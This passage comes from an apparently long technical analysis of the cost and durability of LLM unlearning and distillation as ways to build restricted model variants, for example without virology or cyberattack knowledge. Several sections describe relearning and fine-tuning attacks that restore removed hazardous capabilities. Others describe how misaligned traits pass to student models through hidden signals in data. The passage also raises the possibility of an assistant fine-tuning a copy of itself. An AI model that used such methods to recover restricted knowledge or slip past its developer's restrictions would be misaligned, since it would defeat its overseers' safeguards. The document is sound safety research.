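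Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms. One worsens the model's performance on a forget set, a sample of text from the forget domain, and the other preserves its performance on a retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that differ mainly in how they worsen performance on the forget set.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set:

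loss = −L_forget + L_retain

Both L terms are the usual next-token loss. The minus sign makes training lower the probability of the correct token on text from the forget domain. The first term has no floor, because the loss on that text can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues tried GradDiff on a small English-Korean model, with Korean as the forget domain. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 10^15. The loss on English rose from 4.94 to 5.08.

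Entropy maximisation, or MaxEnt, aims for ignorance instead of error:

loss = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on forget text are from a uniform distribution over tokens. It reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability, so training has a natural place to stop. In the Korean experiment, the loss on Korean text ended at 12.4, close to the 12.45 that uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give, so the model showed almost no remaining ability in Korean. English suffered less than with GradDiff, with a final loss of 4.99.

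Representation misdirection, or RMU, works inside the network. Let h(t) be the activations at a chosen layer for token t, meaning the list of numbers that the layer passes on, and let h₀(t) be the same list in the original model. Then

loss = Σ_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. Training drives the activations for every piece of forget text toward the same meaningless point, and the later layers have nothing useful to work with. In the Korean experiment this did more collateral damage than MaxEnt. Even the gentlest setting raised the English loss to 5.46, and Korean reached only 7.3. In a second experiment, where a model had to forget multiplication and division, RMU cut its accuracy at addition and subtraction from 88% to 62%, against 80% for MaxEnt.

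### What one run costs

The token counts below follow from the settings Lee and colleagues used. They worked with small models of their own and with Gemma 2 2B, an open model that Google had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

| Forget domain and method | Model | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, GradDiff or MaxEnt | 100 million parameters | 100 | 8,192 | 0.8 million | 0.04% |
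| Korean, RMU | 100 million parameters | 500 | 8,192 | 4.1 million | 0.2% |
| Biology or cyberattack, MaxEnt or RMU | Gemma 2 2B | 90 | 10,240 | 0.9 million | 0.00005% |

If those counts cover only the forget text, the total computation is a little over twice as large, because each step also processes retain text and often runs a forward pass through a frozen copy of the original model. For Gemma, the total is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or two cents at the price Vergnes paid.

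Unlearning would cost more on a frontier model than on Gemma, partly because a frontier model needs more memory. Suppose the parent model has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, and uses 100 billion of them on each token. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That comes to 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 560 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $1,100 an hour. If the parent needed a thousand times as much text as Gemma, the run would take around three hours at 20% utilisation and cost about $4,000. The thousandfold multiplier is a guess, but even if it were too low by a factor of a hundred, the run would cost well under 1% of a $245 million pretraining run.

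The developer can also unlearn after post-training. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a method paper discussed below, applies unlearning to finished chat models of up to 34 billion parameters. The variant then starts with the skills its parent learned through reinforcement learning, which at Grok 4's scale could save another $245 million compared with a filtered base. That saving depends on the skills surviving unlearning, and studies mostly check retained skills with exams such as MMLU. A model could keep its exam scores and still get worse at a day-long programming task.

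### The search that each profile needs

Developers rarely find the right unlearning settings on the first try. Roland and colleagues ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps per capability profile, and for each profile they tuned the learning rate and the weight on the retain term, which could range from 50 to 600. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. At the batch size of the Gemma experiments, 2,000 steps would process 0.1% as many tokens as Roland and colleagues used in pretraining. At their pretraining batch size, the figure would be 9%, and a dozen trials would take more compute than training the model did.

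The arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues shows how sensitive these settings are. With a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, GradDiff left accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to remove, at 83%. At 8 × 10⁻⁶ that accuracy fell to 1.5%. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, to 18%, yet at 3 × 10⁻⁵ the model kept 80% of its addition and subtraction and 28% of its multiplication and division. A developer can't interpolate between results like these, and settings that remove virology knowledge may not work for removing virology and cyberattack knowledge together.

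The training text also needs work. Lee and colleagues had trouble unlearning with the standard WMDP collections of sensitive and harmless papers, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspect that the collections differ in so many ways that a model can distinguish them by features other than their subject, and so score well on the unlearning loss while still answering the test questions. They had another language model rewrite both collections as questions and answers in the same format. A developer would have to repeat this for every new domain to be unlearned, with specialists checking the result.

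Fifty trials at $4,000 each would cost $200,000 per profile. Checking durability can easily cost more. Lee and colleagues ran relearning tests of up to 500 steps, compared with 90 for the unlearning, and tried seven kinds of attack at several learning rates. Twenty tests of 500 steps would take more than a hundred times as many steps as the unlearning.

### How quickly the capability returns

Roland and colleagues used the compute ratio to measure MaxEnt on their children's stories. After unlearning, the model's ratio on the forgotten topics was 0.84, and a small fine-tune raised it to 0.98, practically the same as if the model had never unlearned them. In the same test, the ratio for a model trained on filtered data rose from 0.78 to 0.87. MaxEnt preserved the rest of the model well, with a ratio of 0.96 on the core stories, the same as filtering. Fine-tuning also reversed most of the removal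 in their 800-million-parameter models, where the forgotten topics included virology and cybersecurity.

RMU does no better. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports tests by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which a model's WMDP-Bio score returned to 64.7% after unlearning, compared with 64.4% before it. Training on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. According to the survey, Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety training, and that both mostly hide knowledge. This weakens the economic case for unlearning, because the parent model has already had safety training and the developer would be paying for a second layer of about the same strength.

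O'Brien and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo defences added after training. Their strongest baselines used *circuit breaking*, which trains small adapters to make activations on text to be forgotten perpendicular to the original activations. Some of these baselines also trained the model against deliberate disturbances of its activations. Circuit breaking usefully supplemented filtering because it made sensitive material in the prompt harder for a filtered model to use. However, none of their defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with such material in the prompt.

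### Matching a model that never had the capability

The effects of these methods may not last because the methods only crudely imitate a model that never had the capability. Lee and colleagues tested this with a nearly perfect imitation. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical, with a KL divergence close to zero.

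Then the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator recovered its Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result with larger models and arithmetic. The difference came from the imitator's starting weights, not from too little training, since the imitation phase used the same data as pretraining and, for arithmetic, ran for as many steps. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same oracle learned the missing skill about as slowly as the oracle did, which is why distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one can make the removal last.

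So two models can give the same answers while their weights hold different knowledge. Training on outputs penalises a model for producing Korean, and the smallest change that avoids the penalty leaves the knowledge of Korean in the weights and keeps it from affecting the output. No amount of questioning would have distinguished the imitator from the oracle, so a developer that tests an unlearned model only by asking it about virology can't know whether the unlearning removed anything. These were tiny models with half their training text in the forget domain, so the speed of relearning may not carry over to virology in a frontier model, but the distinction between suppression and removal doesn't depend on model size.

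### The strongest methods of 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why standard unlearning is so easy to reverse. They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into independent directions and ranked them by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a great many texts share them. Unlearning mostly moves the model along those directions, and fine-tuning on related text moves it straight back, often undoing more than 90% of the change. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that T steps of fine-tuning undo along direction k is

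recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σ_k² × T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. If fine-tuning undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training must act on the minor ones. The researchers combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients, and with MLP Breaking, which scrambles the outputs of the layers thought to store facts. To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on part of the forgotten material and measured its accuracy on the rest, so that any gain had to come from knowledge the model already had. Random guessing would score 25% on these cyberattack questions.

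| Method | Cyberattack score after unlearning | After fine-tuning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After fine-tuning, the RMU model had regained 91% of the original's margin over guessing, while the model with the full combination had regained only 20%. That is a big improvement, and the extra calculation takes very little compute. However, MCU hardly helps on its own, and most of the gain comes from CIR. The 20.2% score in the sixth row is also somewhat suspicious, because a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. A score well below that may mean the model is identifying the right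 answers and avoiding them, unless the test is small enough for luck to explain it.

Damage to the rest of the model could cost more than the unlearning. RMU raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 21%, and the best combination raised it by 0.1%. On the illustrative learning curve used earlier for the compute ratio, with α = 0.05, those increases correspond to ratios of 0.02 and 0.98, respectively. Plain RMU would therefore lose nearly all the value of pretraining, and the best combination would lose 2%, or about $5 million on a $245 million run. The exponent is only illustrative and the 0.1% is rounded, but the lost quality would still probably cost more than the search.

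Other recent methods give similar results, but with less evidence on durability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on models of 8 and 34 billion parameters, with slightly higher MMLU, but warns that a low WMDP score alone doesn't prove selective forgetting. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than several standard ones but falls short of retraining without the forget data. Lee and colleagues found that a defence can withstand most of their attacks but fail against another, so the 20% figure for MCU should count as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

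### Whether an internal assistant needs durable removal

These durability tests assume that someone will fine-tune the model. An internal alignment assistant runs on the developer's own servers, behind monitors and filters, and outsiders have no access to its weights. If the developer unlearns virology as the last training step and then freezes the model, a relearning test measures an attack that few people could carry out. Suppression would still make it less likely that a misbehaving copy could draw on virology during its work, at a modest cost of $200,000.

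Freezing the weights doesn't make the restriction safe, because some of the recoveries in the survey required no change to the weights. The assistant might also fine-tune a copy of itself, as a filtered assistant could.

The weights probably won't stay frozen either. A research assistant will need more fine-tuning to learn new tools and codebases and to correct the mistakes researchers find. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out that harmless training can accidentally undo unlearning. In one study they cite, a model had stopped producing certain facts about fictional authors, but training on similar questions about other authors brought the names back. The alignment assistant would train on programming tasks, which have far more in common with cyberattacks than the fictional authors have with each other.

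The developer can repeat the unlearning after each update. A better approach is to keep an unrestricted master copy, apply every update to it, and make a new unlearned copy for each release, so that damage from unlearning doesn't build up. With twelve releases a year and a full search for settings each time, this would cost $2.4 million per profile, about 1% of the cost of a second pretraining run. Old settings would often still work, which would reduce the searching needed. Each release would also need new testing, but this looks manageable for monthly releases, and the approach removes much of the need for durable unlearning.

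The plan fails when the model is trained again after the removal. If the assistant learns continuously from its work, training has no end point after which the developer can unlearn. If other teams build their own tools on the restricted model, any of them can accidentally restore its knowledge of virology, and nobody may think to check. The developer also has no control over a stolen copy. These cases require removal that lasts, and filtering the training data has a better record of that than unlearning.

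Making unlearning last can leave a model bad at learning anything. Such a model would pass a relearning test, but its developer would struggle to improve it with further training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how many defences protect retained skills. These defences simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and then train the model to behave as it did before, which penalises useful changes along with the recovered knowledge. The method they propose, Update-Matched Unlearning, instead applies the same simulated update to an undefended reference copy and compares the two afterwards. Changes that both copies share cancel out, so only the effects of the defence count as damage.

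Across the tests, the method lowered recovery by roughly 30 percentage points after harmful fine-tuning and 10 points after harmless fine-tuning, while accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. The tests involved forgetting individual facts, which is much easier to define than forgetting how to attack a computer. Still, an updated assistant needs to learn new tasks and resist relearning what was removed, and developers should measure both.

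### Steering the output with small helper models

If the weights are going to keep the knowledge anyway, a developer could leave them alone and correct the output. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small helper models, p on data that includes the forget domain and q on data without it. At each token, the difference between the helpers' scores shifts the scores of the large model P:

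adjusted score = score_P + α × (score_q − score_p)

This multiplies P's probability for each token by (q/p)^α and rescales the total to 1. Suppose P assigns a sensitive word a probability of 60%, p assigns it 50% and q only 1%. If q/p is the same for every other word, the sensitive word's probability falls to 1.5% with α = 1 and to 0.15% with α = 1.5. Where the helpers assign similar probabilities, as they should on machine learning, P's predictions hardly change.

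The cost moves from training to serving. A large model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token, and two helper models, each with n parameters, together add 4n, so the relative increase is 2n/N. One-billion-parameter helpers add 20% to the compute of a 10-billion-parameter model, but only 2% if the large model has 100 billion active parameters. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations on H100 and B200 chips and found increases close to 2n/N. The helpers run in parallel with the large model, so users wait less than 0.1% longer in most configurations. A 2% increase on a $50 million annual serving bill is $1 million.

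Training two helpers on 20 billion tokens each would cost under $200 at Vergnes's rate. Merchant and Levy can also train the large model to reproduce the steered output, which removes the serving overhead but takes more compute up front. By their formula, for a 100-billion-parameter model and 1-billion-parameter helpers, this saves compute overall once the model has processed about 151 tokens for every token of the extra training. Ten passes through a 50-million-token forget set would put the break-even point at 75 billion tokens. A thousand copies of an assistant, each processing 50 tokens a second, would reach it in under three weeks.

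On TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about fictional authors, Divergence Decoding and a model retrained without those facts both scored 0.78 overall, compared with 0.67 for RMU and 0.64 for GradDiff. Divergence Decoding also preserved all of the model's measured usefulness, while RMU reduced it by about 30%. With helpers from other model families, Divergence Decoding scored at most 0.59, so a developer would want to build its own helpers.

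Virology may be a much harder case. In the TOFU test, the small helpers had been trained on the facts that the large model was supposed to forget, and could flag them exactly. A frontier model's expertise in virology includes chains of reasoning that a 1-billion-parameter model could not follow, whether or not it was trained on the virology papers. Where neither helper can follow the reasoning, their scores will be similar and the large model's answer will pass through almost unchanged. Larger helpers might catch more, but using 10-billion-parameter helpers on a model with 100 billion active parameters would bring the overhead back to 20%.

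## Distilling a restricted model from an unrestricted one

Unlearning changes a model's outputs far more than it changes the knowledge in its weights. To remove virology through distillation, the developer applies unlearning to a copy of the parent model, then trains a new model from scratch (the student) to imitate the outputs of that copy (the teacher). Because the teacher's outputs no longer reveal its knowledge of virology, the student has little to learn it from, and the removal can last almost as well as if the developer had filtered the training data.

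Training a student as large as its parent on as much text takes a third more compute than a second pretraining run. Distillation takes less compute than that run only if the student needs much less text or is smaller than the parent. Small students have performed well after training on about a tenth of their parent's text, but it is unclear whether a full-sized student can match its parent with a fraction of the compute.

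### Learning from probabilities or from text

The richest form of distillation uses the teacher's output probabilities. Teacher and student read the same text, and at each position training pushes the student toward the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary

Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, with a probability of 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. A student trained on the teacher's list also learns which other tokens would have fitted and how well. This is one reason a student may need fewer training tokens than its teacher did.

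A developer can instead have the teacher generate text, such as answers, programs or records of whole tasks, and train the student on it like any other text. Each token then carries less information, but the developer decides what the text covers, and the two models need not share a vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues compare the student to a pupil who learns no algebra because the teacher pretends not to know any. To test the idea, they applied three unlearning methods to English-Korean and arithmetic models, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some resisted it almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked poorly after RMU on arithmetic because the teacher still showed so much of the skill that the student learned it.

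Removing virology from the student's training text, without unlearning it in the teacher first, is simpler but can fail because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the text doesn't. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, and the developer filters out every sentence about the one in the first town. When the teacher reaches the place name in a remaining, harmless sentence about the second town, it gives a high probability to both towns, and the student learns about both. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, Lee and colleagues found that a student could still handle a topic they had removed from the distillation text. Filtering did work for Korean, which rarely appears in the middle of an English sentence.

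Unlearning the teacher first does not always solve the problem either. In another test, a teacher had unlearned how to tell children's stories about trees, yet its student was easy to retrain on them. Virology is mixed into medicine and biology much as trees are mixed into children's stories, so removing it may turn out more like this failure than like the success with Korean. *DUET*, a later method, uses a prompt to make the teacher withhold the unwanted knowledge and trains the student to behave the same way without the prompt. This avoids the search for unlearning settings, but it still requires the teacher to withhold everything that matters.

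### What each token costs

By the rule of six, training a student with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. The forward pass of a teacher of the same size adds 2N, for a total of 8N.

Three things can bring the cost down. Let t be the number of tokens the student trains on, as a share of the parent's pretraining tokens. Let s be the student's size relative to the parent, counting active parameters, and k the number of students that learn from one stored set of teacher outputs. Then

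cost relative to a second pretraining run = t × (s + 1/(3k))

| Student's size | Share of parent's tokens | Students sharing the outputs | Relative cost | Cost if pretraining costs $245 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as parent | 100% | 1 | 133% | $327 million |
| Same as parent | 100% | 3 | 111% | $272 million |
| Same as parent | 75% | 1 | 100% | $245 million |
| Same as parent | 20% | 1 | 27% | $65 million |
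| Half of parent | 20% | 1 | 17% | $41 million |

Distilling into a full-sized student saves compute only if the student trains on less than three quarters of the parent's tokens. Sharing a teacher's outputs among students has limited benefit because the students must have the same capability profile. The vaccine laboratory's model needs virology, so it can't learn from a teacher whose virology knowledge has been removed, and it requires its own teacher and distillation run. Sharing mainly suits a developer that wants one restricted variant in several sizes.

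The extra cost of distillation could be close to zero for a developer that already distils its products. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini families and Apple's models as pretrained with distillation. If such a company is willing to restrict the smaller model, it can apply unlearning to the teacher before distilling it, and the unlearning is the only added cost. If it also wants an unrestricted small model, it needs two distillation runs.

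### UNDO: starting from a damaged copy

A student that starts from random weights has to relearn everything, including English grammar. Lee and colleagues tried to save some of that work with a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They unlearn the forget domain, with MaxEnt in the main experiments, and then damage the unlearned model by blending its weights with random noise:

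new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

Finally, they train the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance in the retain domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The noise has the same distribution as the weights of a newly initialized network. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from entirely random weights. The researchers mostly kept β at 0.1 and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8. The amount of noise mattered much less than how far they shrank the old weights, and shrinking alone (β = 0) can work.

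More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measured durability on a scale where the unlearned model scores 0% after an attempt to retrain it and a model trained on filtered data scores 100%. For Korean, durability rose roughly in line with the compute spent. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. The strongest setting matched the model trained on filtered data, used 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

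That compute figure is a ratio of training steps, so it leaves out the teacher's forward passes. If the steps are the same size, including those passes raises every figure by a third, and 60 to 80% becomes 80 to 107%. For a $245 million pretraining run, distillation would then cost $196 million to $261 million, which leaves little reason to choose it over pretraining again on filtered data. The correction is sound for the arithmetic experiment, where both phases used the same batch size. The language experiment is harder to convert because its listed settings give 240 sequences per step in distillation and 400 in pretraining. If a distillation step did only 60% as much work, that would more than cancel out the teacher's passes.

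The intermediate settings look no better. A reader of the researchers' post pointed out that reaching 50% durability took around 30% of the compute of retraining and called this "brutally expensive". Including the teacher's passes, it would be 40%, or $98 million. Lee and colleagues replied that the percentages are useful for comparing noise levels but should not be treated as hard numbers. They were surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as retraining. One of their guesses is that they had undertrained the original models, so pretraining used unusually little compute. If so, UNDO would take a smaller share of the training budget for a frontier model, since developers train those for much longer.

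The same reader noted that filtering also needs only a small labelled sample, because a classifier can label the rest, as in the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues. Unlearning's small labelling requirement is therefore less of an advantage. Unlearning does let the developer question the teacher and improve it before paying for distillation, whereas a faulty filter shows up only after a model has trained on the filtered data. But a teacher that answers every virology question badly can still pass on knowledge of the subject through the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text. Before committing to distillation from scratch, the developer could first try an UNDO run at about 10% of full compute, followed by a relearning test.

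The most realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, with biology and cyberattack as the forget domains, and took about seven hours on one H200 chip. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse, but the resulting models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. UNDO had clearly outperformed other robust methods on the toy tasks, but here its trade-off between durability and general ability was about the same as theirs.

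The likely reason is that the repair was far too short. The researchers distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to pretrain the model, so they could damage the model only lightly and still repair it.

| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used in the test) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would score 25%, so at α = 0.6 the repaired model retained no measurable knowledge. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the toy models did at that setting, repairing it would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as it got. A company could afford that for a model of this size, but the test does not show that the repair would work.

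### What larger distillation runs have cost

The Swiss-led Apertus project has published unusually complete figures on the resources its training used. It trained its original 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues then distilled that model into three smaller ones, Apertus-v1.1, using 1.7 trillion tokens from the final, highest-quality part of the original corpus (*LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, 2026).

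| Job | FLOP, as reported | Share of parent's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 8B parent | 3.7 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Producing the teacher's outputs, once | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.8% |
| Training the 0.5B student | 0.2 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| Training the 1.5B student | 0.8 × 10^22 | 2.2% |
| Training the 4B student | 2.0 × 10^22 | 5.4% |
| All distillation | 4.4 × 10^22 | 11.9% |

The paper's text gives the total as 2.4 × 10^22, or 6.5% of the parent's pretraining. This is probably a mistake, because the text also describes the total as "less than 12%", which fits the sum of the rows. All the counts are about half of what the rule of six gives, perhaps because the paper counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. This does not affect the percentages.

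Panferov and colleagues ran the teacher once and saved its outputs for all three students. The teacher's vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, so storing every probability would have been impractical. They kept only the 256 highest at each position, which took about 1.5 petabytes after compression. Running the teacher separately for each student would have raised total compute from 4.4 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Saving the teacher's outputs for 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, would take about 32 petabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost about $640,000 a month, far less than the $82 million needed to run a full-sized teacher over all the text behind a $245 million pretraining run.

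The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 61.5% on six tests of reasoning and common sense, compared with 65.0% for the parent. Its training took 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, counting all the compute for the teacher's outputs toward this one student. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained in the ordinary way, took almost three times as much compute and averaged 60.9%. This is a good result for distillation, but the high-quality training text may explain part of it. Panferov and colleagues report no model trained on the same text without a teacher.

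By the cost formula, a student as large as the parent would take about 15% of the parent's pretraining compute on the same 1.7 trillion tokens, which would cost $37 million at Grok 4's scale. But an alignment assistant needs nearly the parent's full ability, and Apertus shows only that a smaller student can come within a few points of the parent on fairly easy tests. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 11% below the parent on average and 20% below at following instructions, although a simplified final stage of post-training may account for part of that gap.

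A restricted variant would also need a different training recipe. The Apertus students learned 90% from the teacher's probabilities and 10% from the actual next token. That 10% is ordinary pretraining, so on unfiltered text it would teach a student virology directly, even if the teacher had unlearned it. The developer would have to drop the next-token training or filter the text.

Busbridge and colleagues looked for general rules behind such results. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the students' final loss. In the formula, a student's loss equals its teacher's loss plus a gap that shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

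In a restricted lineage, damage from unlearning therefore carries over from teacher to student. If the unlearned teacher has become 1% worse at predicting machine-learning text, even a student with unlimited capacity and data will approach that worse level. Plain RMU would make a very poor teacher because it badly damaged general text prediction in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation beats ordinary pretraining only when a teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's training compute stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. A developer with a parent model already has a teacher, and the rising limit favours distillation for large models. But given enough compute, ordinary pretraining always matches distillation. If a developer is willing to use as much compute on the variant as it used on the parent, distillation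 offers no advantage in quality, and pretraining on filtered data avoids running the teacher.

"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, a problem known as the capacity gap. The gap depends on how much the student can learn as well as on its size. A full-sized student trained on only a tenth of its parent's tokens is a weaker learner than its teacher, so equal size does not guarantee avoiding the problem. The paper's experiments stop far short of frontier scale, and none used a teacher that had undergone unlearning.

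### Copying the gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining accounts for only about half the cost of a recent frontier model, and the results of the other half may be much cheaper to copy. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that a developer can transfer what a model learned in reinforcement learning back into its base model for a very small fraction of the original run's cost.

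We should expect this because, during reinforcement learning, the model generates huge numbers of attempts, many of them failures, and may get only one reward after hours of work. A student that imitates the finished model sees mostly successful attempts and can learn from every token.

By a rough calculation, distillation could cost far less than reinforcement learning. If the parent generates a million records of completed tasks, each 50,000 tokens long, and both models have 100 billion active parameters, generation takes 10^22 FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10^22. At $2 per chip-hour, with 10% utilisation for generation and 30% for training, the total is about $110,000. A million records is a guess, but even a hundred times as many would cost $11 million, compared with about $245 million for reinforcement learning at Grok 4's scale.

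Distillation could remove a large expense from the filtering approach. A developer could pretrain a second base model on filtered data and then distill the parent's agent skills into it, without repeating reinforcement learning. However, the filtered model would have a different base from the parent's, and Redwood Research expects distillation to be cheapest when the two models share a base.

Distillation also gives the developer more control over what the student practises. Security tasks, like those that made Kimi better at hacking, may improve the parent's general ability. A developer could keep them in the parent's training but omit them from the records it uses to teach the student. The student would still gain whatever hacking ability comes with good programming.

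Redwood Research is much less sure about pretraining. It expects distillation to take less compute than the original run but does not know how much less. It leaves open, for example, whether distilling from GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, could produce an equally good base model with one fifth of the training compute. If the student is as large as the teacher and the teacher's forward passes are counted, that much compute is enough to train on 15% of the original tokens.

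The later Apertus results make this look more plausible but don't settle it. The 4-billion-parameter student used 9% of its parent's compute, but it was half the size and performed somewhat worse. A fair test would compare a distilled model with an ordinary one made with the same recipe at the same cost.

The alignment assistant may be an easier case, because it does not need everything the parent knows. Redwood Research thinks distillation could be substantially cheaper when the developer wants only some of the parent's abilities. Pretraining on less data would not work as well, because unrelated text also improves a model's general skill. A distilled model can get some of that improvement from its parent without training on the unrelated text.

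Future models may be harder to distill. If they do much of their reasoning in internal activations instead of written words, their text will show less of how they reached an answer. Redwood Research expects that this could make distillation on text much less efficient.

### Missing skills and hidden traits

A student model may not learn every ability the developer wants it to have. If the transfer data contains short programming exercises but no multi-day experiments, for example, the student may be poor at research. The teacher can produce the missing examples on demand, but only if someone knows what is missing. Redwood Research points out that developers will struggle to predict which knowledge a model will need, and so will be tempted to include more. The restriction becomes harder to preserve with each addition.

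The student can also learn traits the developer did not mean to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in 2026, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can spread the same way.

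Cloud and colleagues originally found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. They theorized that if two networks start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs makes it more like the other in general, whatever the outputs are about. A developer might conclude that a student with fresh weights would be safe.

Newer experiments contradict that, showing that shared starting weights strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models and varied their starting weights, training data, data order, size and architecture. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students trained on numbers gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control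 did, with a median rise among those students of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise among them of 0.8 points. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

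Training a student on the teacher's output probabilities passes traits on more easily. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in their main comparison, students that shared a model with the teacher had no consistent advantage. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. Much of the transfer came from the probabilities of the animals' names, even though the names never appeared in the text. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model.

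This resembles the data-centre problem. As a precaution that takes little effort, a developer could remove virology terms from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text. This might not catch everything. Tang and colleagues tested only simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, and detailed knowledge of viruses is much harder to pass on through unrelated text because it consists of thousands of separate facts.

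For an alignment assistant, a more serious risk is inheriting its parent's misalignment. UNDO seems especially likely to pass it on, because it saves compute by keeping part of the parent's weights, and in the tests with numbers, traits passed most strongly between identical models. Starting from random weights doesn't rule this out, since a student that learns from probabilities can pick up traits from an unrelated model. Redwood Research warns that a student might rebuild much of its teacher's internal structure from the teacher's outputs, even if no single example shows bad behavior. A model pretrained separately on filtered text avoids inheriting misalignment this way, unless the developer later uses distillation to copy the parent's reinforcement learning into it.

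## Getting several variants out of one training run

A developer that decides before pretraining which subjects to restrict can produce both its main model and a restricted variant in one run. It can hold the sensitive text back until the end of pretraining and give it only to the copies that need it. Or it can mix the text in from the start, confine what the model learns from it to a small group of weights, and delete those weights from the restricted variant. On models of up to 5 billion parameters, both approaches come close to matching separate filtered runs while using about the compute of one. But a developer that wants only one restricted variant can save at most half of its pretraining compute, and it must build its main model with a method that nobody has tested at frontier scale.

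### Branching from a filtered base

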